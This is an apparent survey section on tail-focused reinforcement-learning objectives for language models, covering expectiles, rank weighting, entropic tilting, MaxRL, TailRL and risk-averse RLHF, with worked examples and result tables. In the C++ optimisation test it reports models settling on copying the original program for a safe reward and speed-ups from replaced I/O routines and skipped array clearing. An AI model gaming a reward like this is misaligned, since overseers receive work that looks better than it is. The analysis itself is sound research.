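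Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues analyse regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's quantile over all training episodes. Their bound adds the bias from smoothing to an estimation error proportional to 1/β. The bias is zero once β is smaller than ρ, the width of the narrowest flat stretch just below τ in any policy's quantile function. Since ρ is unknown, they shrink the band slowly, setting β = τ/ln(e + t) in episode t, so training starts with CVaR and moves towards the exact quantile. For τ = 50% and ρ = 5%, β reaches ρ only after about 22,000 episodes. They also prove that on some problems every learning method has regret proportional to 1/ρ, so part of the difficulty comes from the quantile objective itself.

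They tested an approximate version on a seller who sees up to ten random offers, worth 0 to 24, and must decide when to accept. The seller accepted any first offer of at least 14 when trained for the 10% quantile, but waited for 24 when trained for the 90% quantile. For the median, the total shortfall over 2,000 episodes was 1.15, compared with 9.13 for the best of six standard methods. But those methods don't optimise a quantile, and the test included no unsmoothed quantile learner, so it doesn't show how much the smoothing helped. The method also estimates every transition probability in a small environment, which isn't feasible for a language model, so only the objective could carry over.

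### Expectiles

Luo and Delage smooth over rewards instead of quantile levels. The standard rule for learning a quantile raises the current estimate by α when a reward is above it and lowers it by 1 − α when a reward is below it, regardless of the size of the gap. Their theoretical analysis uses a softened rule that makes the change proportional to the gap when the gap is smaller than a width κ. At κ = 1, the change is proportional to the gap whatever its size, and the estimate converges to an expectile instead of a quantile.

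The expectile ξ at level ν is the number that satisfies

ν E[max(R − ξ, 0)] = (1 − ν) E[max(ξ − R, 0)].

The expectile is the mean at ν = 0.5, and a smaller ν gives more weight to low rewards. For the ten rewards and ν = 0.1, the expectile is 3 because the two rewards below 3 fall short by a total of 3, the other eight exceed it by a total of 27, and 0.9 × 3 = 0.1 × 27.

*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy gradient for the expectile. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so its cautious objectives have ν above 0.5.) Each rollout's weight is R − ξ, its reward minus the expectile, multiplied by ν if the reward is above ξ and by 1 − ν if it is below. The trainer then divides the gradient by the average multiplier. Before this division, the two worst rollouts in the example have weights of −1.8 and −0.9, and the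 other eight have weights between 0.1 and 0.7. The standard CVaR estimator at α = 20% would give weight to only one of the ten rollouts. The expectile weights sum to zero by definition, so the advantages are centred without an added baseline.

Expectiles also work with right-or-wrong rewards. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the expectile is νp/(νp + (1 − ν)(1 − p)), which rises smoothly with p. At ν = 0.1, a prompt with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.8 and one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.13, compared with 5 and 0 under CVaR at 20%.

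With expectiles, however, very good outcomes can offset bad ones. Changing the reward of 10 to 1,000 raises the expectile from 3 to 17, which is higher than nine of the ten rewards, while the 20% CVaR stays at 1.5. Expectiles are therefore a doubtful choice for preventing rare harm unless the reward has a fixed upper limit.

Patel and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their gradient estimate is at most C/m for m rollouts. The estimate is biased for any finite m, and C can grow as 1/ν⁶ as ν approaches zero, so the guarantee is weak for extreme tails.

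Patel and colleagues compared the method with average-reward training, a mean-variance method and CVaR on three simulated control tasks. It had the best expectile, the objective it optimizes, on all three. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it also had a higher average return than average-reward training, 1,055 compared with 340. They have no theoretical explanation for the higher average, and the return varied widely between test episodes.

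### OrderGrad: choosing weights by rank

OrderGrad, from Parmas and colleagues, covers both tails with one formula. The trainer sorts k rewards from lowest to highest, gives the jth lowest a weight wⱼ, and maximises the expected weighted sum:

J = E[w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + wₖR₍ₖ₎].

Changing the objective only requires changing the weights. The following examples use k = 4, with values averaged over all 210 ways to choose four of the ten rewards.

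| Objective | Weights, lowest to highest reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 5.40 |
| Worst of four (roughly CVaR at 25%) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.46 |
| Bottom two of four (roughly CVaR at 50%) | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 3.58 |
| Median | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 5.43 |
| Top two of four | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 7.22 |
| Best-of-4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 8.28 |

These values are approximate for CVaR because k is small. The average of the worst 25% of the ten rewards is 2.0, not 2.46. To see where the difference comes from, replace each reward by its quantile level u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when rewards are continuous. The jth lowest of k uniform numbers follows a Beta(j, k + 1 − j) distribution, so

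E[R₍ⱼ₎] = ∫ Q(u) b(u) du,

where b is the density of that distribution. Each rank therefore measures a smooth average of quantiles, centred on the level j/(k + 1). For the median, the standard deviation of this average is 19 percentage points at k = 5 and 5 points at k = 101.

The worst of five has weight 5(1 − u)⁴ at level u, which puts about a third of the total weight above the 20% level. For the average of the lowest 20 of 100, the weight drops from almost full to almost zero between roughly the 10% and 30% levels. This sharper cutoff explains why a larger k came closer to CVaR in Parmas and colleagues' one-dimensional test, though with a noisier gradient.

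To estimate the gradient, the trainer samples a group of N rollouts, with N larger than k. OrderGrad generalises the MaxPO advantage by replacing the highest reward in each set of k with the weighted sum. With Aᵢ as the resulting advantage of rollout i, the gradient estimate is

(k/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x).

This estimate is unbiased for J. For about 10,000 rewards, calculating the advantages takes about a millisecond.

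Under the worst-of-four objective, the ten rewards have advantages of −2.43, −1.32, 0.07, 0.47 (twice) and 0.55 (five times). All ten rollouts contribute, although the objective still doesn't distinguish among the five best. The smooth weights also reduce the problem of flat tails. With right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt that the model solves with probability p has weight 4p³, which is zero only when p is zero. But at p = 0.1 the weight is only 0.004, so the model still learns little from prompts it usually gets wrong.

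Parmas and colleagues tested lower-tail weighting on a simulated portfolio in which one asset had high returns but a 10% chance of crashing in each training episode. They used batches of 256 episodes with k = 128, and OrderGrad put equal weight on the lowest 20% of ranks. Average-reward training put 70% of the money in the risky asset, while OrderGrad put in 16%. In a test with a 35% chance of a crash, the average-reward policy lost money in 35% of runs and the OrderGrad policy in 0.5%. The OrderGrad policy was safer but had a lower average return, 10.7% instead of 14.6%.

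*GOPO* (2026) uses ranks differently, for language-model tasks without a verifier. It discards reward sizes and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. In a group of five they are always 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. There is no cutoff, and swapping two neighbouring answers changes their advantages by only 4/(N − 1) each. But GOPO doesn't emphasise either tail, whereas OrderGrad keeps the reward sizes and lets the trainer choose the tail.

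### Top two of four on language models

For mathematics, Parmas and colleagues averaged the top m of k rewards instead of using only the highest. With right-or-wrong rewards, the top-two-of-four objective gives a prompt full credit if at least two of four answers are correct, and half credit if only one is. If each answer is correct with probability p, the prompt's weight is 2(1 − p)²(1 + 2p). This is 1.9 at p = 0.1, compared with 2.9 for best-of-4, and 1.0 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.5. The objective therefore still favours hard prompts, but gives more weight than best-of-4 to those of medium difficulty.

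They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight rollouts per prompt. All the methods divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the prompt weights differed from those given by these formulas. The scores in the table are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 1,024 answers sampled per problem. The second column, calculated by counting subsets, shows how many groups of eight have a nonzero gradient when half of the model's answers are correct.

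| Training objective | Groups with a gradient | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@256 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 31.0% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| Average reward (GRPO) | 99% | 41.1% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| Best-of-2 (MaxPO) | 96% | 40.3% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 77.9% |
| Best-of-4 (MaxPO) | 63% | 35.9% | 78.5% | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Top two of four | 85% | 41.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 79.8% |
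| Best-of-6 (MaxPO) | 14% | 31.9% | 76.8% | 33.1% | 79.3% |
| Top two of six | 36% | 37.0% | 81.2% | 39.9% | 80.2% |
| Top three of six | 63% | 37.8% | 80.2% | 39.3% | 79.0% |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, replacing best-of-4 with the top two of four raised pass@1 by almost 6 percentage points and pass@256 by about 2.5. The top-two version had about the same pass@1 as GRPO, but its pass@256 was 9 points higher. GRPO's pass@256 fell below that of the untrained model.

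The results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are less favourable. GRPO had the highest pass@1, 1.7 points above the top two of four. On pass@256, best-of-4 was 0.4 points ahead of the top two of four. Even on Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO clearly led on one benchmark, Minerva, with a pass@1 of 41.6% against 36.4%.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Parmas and colleagues also ran their method with the top one of two, which is nominally the same objective as MaxPO's best-of-2. The two runs differed by up to 1.4 points in the averages, and by 5 points in pass@1 on Minerva for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gain over best-of-4 in pass@1 on Qwen3-4B-Base is well above this level of noise, but the differences in pass@256 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B aren't.

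Raising k from 4 to 6 while averaging the top two lowered pass@1 on Qwen3-4B-Base by 4.5 points and raised pass@256 by only 0.2. Parmas and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between exploration and single-answer accuracy, but the gain in pass@256 is too small to support the claim that exploration improved. Best-of-6 hardly improved on the untrained model. With eight rollouts, best-of-6 has a gradient only when one or two answers are correct. Averaging the top three extends this range to four correct answers.

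In the table, pass@1 generally rises with the share of groups that have a gradient, which suggests that smoothing helps partly by making more groups usable. However, the objectives with more usable groups also put more weight on prompts of medium difficulty, which could raise pass@1 by itself.

Rank weights also let a trainer apply different rewards to different rollouts. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Parmas and colleagues rewarded correctness in the top two of four answers and penalised length in the longest two. They compared this with GRPO, using correctness minus a length penalty as the reward for every answer.

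| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| GRPO with length penalty | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| Top two of four | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| Top two of four, with length penalty on the longest two | 40.3% | 77.8% |

OrderGrad made answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy, while GRPO collapsed into very short outputs and performed worse than the untrained model. But Parmas and colleagues report only one penalty strength for each method, so a weaker penalty might have worked for GRPO.

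### How much to smooth

More smoothing can give a steadier gradient, but of a different objective. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows why a small amount can still be worthwhile. Its training method uses reciprocal weights, which become very noisy when successes are rare, and a smoothing factor ε evens them out. The paper proves that the bias grows in proportion to ε, so the squared bias grows as ε². If the variance starts to fall as soon as ε rises above zero, then for small ε the variance falls faster than the squared bias grows.

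When the amount of smoothing, ε, is small, the mean squared error is roughly V − aε + b²ε², where V is the variance without smoothing, a is the rate at which smoothing reduces the variance, and bε is the bias. The error is lowest at ε = a/(2b²). Doubling the number of rollouts halves V and a, so it also halves the best ε if b stays the same.

The best amount also depends on the task. On three small arcade games, Parmas and colleagues averaged the top m of ten values and got the best results with m = 9, which is close to maximising the average reward.

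## Exponential and log-probability weighting of rare high rewards

With soft quantiles and rank weights, the trainer still chooses which part of the reward distribution to emphasise. Two other families of objectives have no cutoff. One weights rollouts by an exponential function of their reward, and the other maximises the log-probability of success.

### The entropic objective

The entropic objective is

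J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where β sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. Its gradient is

∇J = (1/β) E[(exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)]) ∇log π].

The fraction averages 1, so subtracting 1 from it works as a baseline. In a group of N rollouts the trainer replaces the expectation with m, the group's average of exp(βR), and each rollout gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (1/β)(exp(βRᵢ)/m − 1).

This reweighting by exp(βR) is called exponential tilting. The advantages sum to zero over the group. The gradient has some bias in small groups because m includes the rollout's own reward.

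When β is close to zero, exp(βR) is roughly 1 + βR, and the advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean. To the next order, J is the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance of the reward, so a positive β favours spread. As β goes to infinity, J approaches the highest reward the policy can produce. A negative β emphasises low rewards instead, and as β goes to negative infinity, J approaches the lowest.

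Suppose four rollouts earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and β = 5. The values of exp(βR) are 2.7, 12.2, 12.2 and 90.0, so the best rollout has 77% of the total weight, the middle two have 10% each and the worst has 2%. The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 1.6 out of 4. All four rollouts have nonzero advantages (−0.18, −0.12, −0.12 and 0.41), but the best one largely determines the update.

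How uneven the weights become depends on β multiplied by the spread of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no rollout can weigh more than exp(β) times as much as another. At β = 2 that limit is 7.4, which keeps the effective sample size above 42% of the group. At β = 8 the limit is almost 3,000, so one rollout can carry nearly all the weight.

Exponential weights can be noisier than a hard cutoff. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best 5% of rewards average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and tilting with β = 2.06 shifts the mean to the same point. The true gradient is 1 in both cases, but the variance per rollout is about 290 with tilting, compared with 45 for a known cutoff. The exponential weight keeps growing beyond the cutoff, so a few extreme rewards dominate the estimate. Milder tilting reduces the variance to 9.6 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 0.5.

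### Risk-sensitive GRPO

Jiang and colleagues use this advantage in GRPO and call the method risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO). They prove that average-reward training can make the best answer less probable. Suppose a policy gives 90% probability to an answer with reward 0.6, 9% to one with reward 0, and 1% to the best answer, with reward 1. The table shows how one small step changes the log-probability of the best answer, per unit of learning rate, assuming a separate weight for each answer and an exact gradient.

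| β | Change | Change if the objective omits the factor 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average reward) | −0.032 | – |
| 2 | −0.012 | −0.02 |
| 4 | +0.003 | +0.01 |
| 8 | +0.039 | +0.31 |
| 20 | +0.087 | +1.74 |
| 50 | +0.036 | +1.80 |

At low β, the best answer loses probability because the common answer is also better than average and gains much more. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always makes the best answers more probable, but that raising β beyond some point slows this increase. In their bandit experiment, policies escaped the mediocre peak when β was at least 4, and convergence eventually slowed as β rose further. The last column shows that the slowdown comes from the factor 1/β. These results assume exact gradients. A sampled group of 16 rollouts would usually miss the best answer, and the update would then favour the answer worth 0.6.

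With right-or-wrong rewards, RS-GRPO changes only how much each prompt counts. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove that its advantages equal the centred rewards multiplied by

(e^β − 1)/(β(1 − p + p e^β)),

where p is the share of correct answers in the group. At β = 2 this factor is 1.9 for p = 0.1 and 0.47 for p = 0.9. Pass@4 gives almost no weight to a prompt with p = 0.9, so RS-GRPO learns much more from prompts that the model usually solves.

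Jiang and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems with β = 2. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | RS-GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@32 | RS-GRPO pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two pass@k methods reached a pass@32 of 49.8% and 51.0%, higher than RS-GRPO's, but their pass@1 was more than two points lower. Across five of the benchmarks, 8% of problems went from no correct answers under GRPO to a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. RS-GRPO did slightly worse on easy problems, where 3% fell from perfect accuracy to between 60% and 100% and 1% made the opposite move. With hundreds of samples per problem, RS-GRPO didn't beat the untrained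 versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In a sweep over β = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models, models trained with a higher β solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. Pass@32 improved by about 5 points over GRPO. Pass@1 rose by 1 to 2 points on the 7B model with a well-chosen β, such as 2. Jiang and colleagues link the slower reward growth to their theoretical result, but a noisier gradient could also slow it, and the sweep doesn't separate the two explanations.

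Jiang and colleagues tried decaying β from a high initial value, switching to average reward partway through training, and using a larger β for harder prompts. None of these beat a constant β = 2 on pass@1.

Yu and colleagues had more success varying β within an answer. They trained diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and reveal tokens over many steps. Their β is highest when a block of text is fully masked and falls towards half that value as tokens appear. On two models and four mathematics benchmarks, this method beat GRPO at every number of samples from 1 to 64. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 3.9% to 9.6%. The gains persisted when they rescaled the advantages to match GRPO's overall size, so larger updates alone don't explain them. However, Yu and colleagues chose checkpoints and schedules using the evaluation curves, and their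 error bars cover repeated sampling from one trained model rather than repeated training.

### Choosing β separately for each group

A constant β is harder to use when the reward scale differs between tasks or shrinks during training. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduce TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single scientific or engineering problem. They want one record-breaking solution and have no use for the model afterwards, so its average reward doesn't matter. They found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small β made the advantages vanish later, when the remaining improvements were tiny.

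TTT-Discover therefore limits how far the tilted policy may diverge from the current one, and chooses β to meet that limit. In a group of N rollouts, the current policy corresponds to equal weights of 1/N. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tilted weights wᵢ from equal weights is

D = ln N − H, with H = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ.

The quantity exp(H) is an entropy-based effective sample size. If the limit is D = ln 2, exp(H) equals N/2, so the effective sample size is always half the group. For the rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, reaching this limit requires β ≈ 5.4.

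Now suppose training has shrunk the gaps between rewards to a hundredth of their former size, so the rewards are 0.902, 0.905, 0.905 and 0.909. With β still at 5.4, every weight would be within one percentage point of 25%, and the model would learn almost nothing. Holding the divergence fixed instead raises β to 540 and restores the original weights. TTT-Discover also omits the factor 1/β from the objective, so the large β doesn't shrink the update.

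The same rule can amplify meaningless differences. If a noisy measurement separates four equally good solutions by 0.001, the one that happens to score highest gets about as much weight as a real breakthrough would. Ties also limit the method, because no β can make the divergence as large as ln 2 when more than half the group shares the highest reward.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TTT-Discover to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 50 steps on each problem, with 8 groups of 64 rollouts per step. A run cost about $500. On one GPU programming task, the resulting code ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The method also improved the best known bound for Erdős' minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. These records reflect both the objective and a tree-search rule that picks promising earlier solutions as starting points for new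 attempts.

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that TTT-Discover's solutions quickly became alike. They ran it with Qwen3-8B and groups of eight on four mathematical problems. By the fifth epoch, the entropy of solution types had fallen to an average of 0.65 bits, equivalent to two types split about 83% to 17%. Their version, which adds a bonus for text on which several copies of the model disagree, kept entropy at 1.42 bits and found a better solution on three of the four problems.

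Riaz and colleagues blame the loss of variety on maximising expected reward, but TTT-Discover's objective favours the maximum reward. A more likely cause is that the method concentrates each update on a few top solutions and then starts new attempts from them. Riaz and colleagues also used much smaller groups than the 64 rollouts of the original set-up.

### Maximising the log-probability of success

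MaxRL, introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is for right-or-wrong rewards. If p is the probability of a correct answer, MaxRL maximises log p instead of p. Since ∇log p = (1/p) ∇p, a prompt solved 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight of one that the model always solves.

The gradient of log p is the average of ∇log π over correct answers, so the trainer sums ∇log π over the K correct rollouts and divides by K. Average-reward training divides the same sum by N, the total number of rollouts. If K is zero, there is no update.

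A group contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected weight on a prompt is

(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

This is the sum of the weights for pass@1 through pass@N, each divided by its number of attempts. It equals 1 for N = 1, which is average-reward training, and approaches 1/p as N grows. In practice, MaxRL subtracts a baseline, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 1/K − 1/N and each wrong answer −1/N. Groups without a correct answer still produce no update, so the baseline changes N to N − 1 in the formula.

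| Probability of a correct answer | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, β = 8 | Pass@4 | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Log p, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a very large β, the entropic advantages for right-or-wrong rewards become MaxRL's advantages multiplied by a constant. Unlike pass@k with a large k, both methods still give easy prompts non-negligible weight. In the earlier example with half the prompts at p = 0.5 and half at p = 0.01, pass@16 gave the easy prompts almost no weight. MaxRL with 16 rollouts gives the easy prompts a weight of 2.0 and the hard ones 14.0, so the easy prompts can still help stabilize the update.

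On a single prompt, dividing by the number of correct answers, K, instead of the number of samples, N, hardly changes the noise relative to the size of the gradient. The choice matters more across a batch, because groups with one correct answer have the noisiest gradients. If gradient noise is independent between correct answers, a group with one correct answer out of 16 has an eighth of the noise variance of a group with eight under average-reward training, but eight times as much under MaxRL.

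*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) extends the weighting to p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives average reward and γ = 1 gives MaxRL. At γ = 2, the group with one success has about 160 times the noise variance of the group with eight. Zheng proves that this noise grows with the square of the scale applied to each group, and argues that the best γ also depends on the evaluation metric and on how easily each prompt's success rate changes. Moving closer to 1/p, or beyond it, therefore isn't necessarily better. The paper supports its argument with mathematics and a stylised example, but no training runs.

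*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the gradient variance of MaxRL with and without a baseline. Subtracting the baseline generally reduced the variance, especially with few rollouts. Because both versions are MaxRL, the comparison doesn't show whether MaxRL's gradients are noisier than those of average-reward training. In mathematics, given a perfect verifier, MaxRL was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra samples into solved problems.

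### Extending log-probability to graded rewards

MaxRL needs a definition of success, but many tasks have graded rewards. A trainer could pick a threshold and call everything above it correct, but the model would then have no reason to improve an answer that had already passed. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, use every threshold at once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and p(τ) is the probability of a reward above τ, their method, TailRL, maximises

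J = ∫ log p(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

The logarithm gives each reward level a weight of 1/p(τ), so levels that the policy rarely reaches count more. Without it, this integral would be the average reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, p(τ) is the same at every threshold, so TailRL becomes MaxRL.

To estimate the gradient, the trainer sorts the rewards in a group from lowest to highest and calculates the weights in order:

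ωᵢ = ωᵢ₋₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/(N − i + 1), starting from r₀ = ω₀ = 0.

Each interval of reward is divided equally among the rollouts that reach its upper end. For the rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, all four rollouts reach 0.2, so each gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. Three reach 0.5, so they split the next 0.3 and each gets another 0.1. Only the best rollout reaches 0.9, so it gets all of the last 0.4. The weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55.

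TailRL's weights always sum to the group's highest reward, here 0.9. The best rollout has 61% of the total, and the effective sample size is 2.3 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for the entropic objective at β = 5. TailRL's weights are also less sensitive to extreme rewards. If the best reward doubled to 1.8, its share would rise to 81% under TailRL but to 99.7% under exponential weighting. Subtracting the mean weight gives centred advantages of −0.175, −0.075, −0.075 and 0.325.

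TailRL has no β or k to tune, but its objective depends on the group size. If the policy reaches a reward level 1% of the time, that level's weight should be 100. But most groups of 16 contain no rollout that reaches it and so provide no information about it, which lowers its expected weight to 14. Sampling 16 separate groups of 16 for the prompt would reduce the noise but leave the expected weight at 14, while pooling the same 256 rollouts into one group would raise it to 92. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that a group of N rollouts gives an unbiased gradient for the sum of best-of-1 through best-of-N, each divided by its number of attempts. Centring the weights removes the last term. For average reward, or best-of-k with a fixed k, a larger group changes the noise but not the objective.

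Group sizes are hard to compare because a better result with more rollouts may come from a steadier gradient, a stronger emphasis on rare rewards, or both.

### Four tests of TailRL

The first test was to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. With 16 rollouts per image, TailRL was more accurate than GRPO or RLOO with 1,024. An average-reward gradient from 1,024 rollouts has little sampling noise, so the difference in objective probably explains most of the gap. The lead was largest on the hardest images, which had very small or nearly full-frame objects. On these, TailRL reached an average overlap of 0.49, and the others reached about 0.30.

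The policy could choose among only 6.25 million boxes, so Ramasubramanian and colleagues could also calculate the exact gradient of the full objective. As group size increased, the direction of TailRL's sampled gradient got closer to that of the exact gradient. This measurement combines the effects of lower noise and the change of objective. They also recorded gradient sizes, but they didn't measure gradient variance in any of their tests.

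An experiment on the same task tested the effect of using a single overlap threshold. When MaxRL was trained to treat any overlap above 0.5 as correct, it matched TailRL at that threshold, with about 78% of boxes passing. At a threshold of 0.9, only 2% of its boxes passed, compared with 39% for TailRL.

The second test trained small models, with 3 million parameters, to find the shortest path through a maze. The starting models succeeded in between 0.01% and 0.8% of attempts. GRPO and RLOO didn't improve reliably from the weakest starting points, but TailRL did. Its advantage largely disappeared when the starting model succeeded more often. Each step used 4,096 rollouts, so a model with a success rate of 0.01% found a shortest path about once every two steps. The model could also learn from partial credit for getting closer to the goal, so a task that rewards only complete success would be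 much harder.

Group size mattered here too. Starting from a 0.02% success rate, TailRL hardly learned with groups of 4 but improved sharply with groups of 16. GRPO and RLOO stayed at or near zero even with larger groups.

The third test used vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained to click on the right part of a computer screen. TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt, but TailRL gained more from repeated sampling. With 8 attempts on the smaller model and 4 on the larger one, it matched the success rate RLOO reached with 1,024. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained each model size only once with each method, so these ratios could change with another seed. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test items but not for differences between training runs.

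The last task was to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was the rewritten program's speed-up over the original if it passed every test, and 0 otherwise. Copying the original therefore guaranteed a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites by Qwen3-1.7B were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. If every program had these rates, only 29% of groups of 16 rewrites would contain one that was correct and faster.

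Suppose a group contains 12 wrong programs, three copies of the original program and one program that runs three times as fast as the original. With the group mean as the baseline, average-reward training gives the fast program about 4 times the advantage of a copy, and TailRL gives it 33 times the advantage of a copy. The ratio is larger under TailRL because it splits the first unit of reward among the four correct programs and gives the other two units to the fast program alone.

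GRPO and RLOO settled early in training on the safe solution of copying the original program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward levelled off just below 1. TailRL's programs were correct less often, but their average reward reached 2.92, so GRPO and RLOO did worse even on the quantity they were maximising. On 878 new problems, the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original with TailRL, 0.98 times with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO. These figures come from three training runs per method, each lasting one epoch, and TailRL was still improving at the end.

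The speed-ups may not come from better algorithms. In the one full example that Ramasubramanian and colleagues print, TailRL's program ran 27 times as fast as the original in their processor simulator. It used the same algorithm, but replaced the input and output routines and no longer cleared a large array first. They didn't test TailRL against PKPO on this task, so we don't know whether an ordinary best-of-k objective would also have avoided copying.

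## Training language models against their worst outputs

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion requests and one answer in a million is dangerous, for a total of 1,000 dangerous answers. If an ordinary answer scores 5 and a dangerous one scores −100, the dangerous answers lower the average score by only about 0.0001. That is far less than the sampling error of a training batch, so a trainer who watches only the average would never notice them.

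### Why rare failures are hard to unlearn

Average-reward training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples that answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* explains that otherwise the probability falls only because other answers become more likely or because the model generalises from similar bad ones. As bad answers become rarer, the model has fewer bad samples to learn from, so improvement slows.

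A model with one weight shows how severe the slowdown is. Let p be the probability of the bad answer, let the weight be its log-odds, and let the bad answer earn c less than the good one. The gradient of the average reward is −c p(1 − p), and a small change in the weight changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount. When p is small, p therefore falls at a rate proportional to p². Going from 1% to 0.1% takes almost ten times as many steps as going from 10% to 1%, even with exact gradients. Sampling makes this worse because at 0.1% only 12% of batches of 128 answers contain a bad answer.

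With right-or-wrong rewards, once failures are rarer than α, the CVaR gradient is 1/α times the ordinary one. At α = 5%, the model learns 20 times as fast for the same learning rate, but each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate still takes about ten times as long as the last.

### Risk-averse RLHF

The starting point for CVaR training of language models is risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), from Chaudhary and colleagues. It samples one completion per prompt and uses PPO to update the model on only the lowest-scoring completions in the batch, so the tail consists of completions to different prompts.

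The kept fraction shrinks during training, on a schedule adapted from CeSoR's falling risk level. Chaudhary and colleagues want the model to train on good completions first, so they start from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and use whole batches at the beginning. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025, the version with full appendices) uses batches of 128 completions and keeps all of them for the first 30 iterations. The number kept then falls linearly until 95% of the way through training. For movie reviews the target α is 40%, so the last 10 of 194 iterations use 52 completions each. For one of the toxicity tasks it is 20%, and the last 15 of 288 iterations use 26. Over the whole run, about 73% of the review completions and 62% of the toxicity completions contribute to an update.

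RA-RLHF's update differs from the CVaR gradient derived earlier, whose quantile baseline makes every weight in the tail negative or zero. RA-RLHF instead subtracts the predictions of a value network trained on the kept completions, then shifts and scales the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some bad completions therefore get positive advantages for being less bad than the rest. In the earlier Gaussian example with α = 20%, replacing the quantile with the tail's own mean shrinks the expected gradient from 1 to 0.22, before any rescaling. This problem disappears on the most hostile prompts, where all likely completions fall in the tail and the method raises the average reward. RA-RLHF probably works mainly as extra training on such prompts.

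Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In the first, the model continues a movie review and earns reward for positive sentiment. In the other two, it continues online comments or web text and earns reward for avoiding toxicity. The table shows average classifier scores for completions of the worst test prompts by GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Higher scores are better, and the ± values are standard deviations over three training runs.

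| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The two toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain on reviews is bigger but less certain, since it is only about twice its standard error.

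The evaluation also defines the tail by prompts. For reviews, the tail consists of prompts that themselves score −2.5 or lower, and the table reports averages over their completions. These results therefore show that RA-RLHF handles hostile prompts better, but not whether it reduces rare toxic replies to ordinary prompts.

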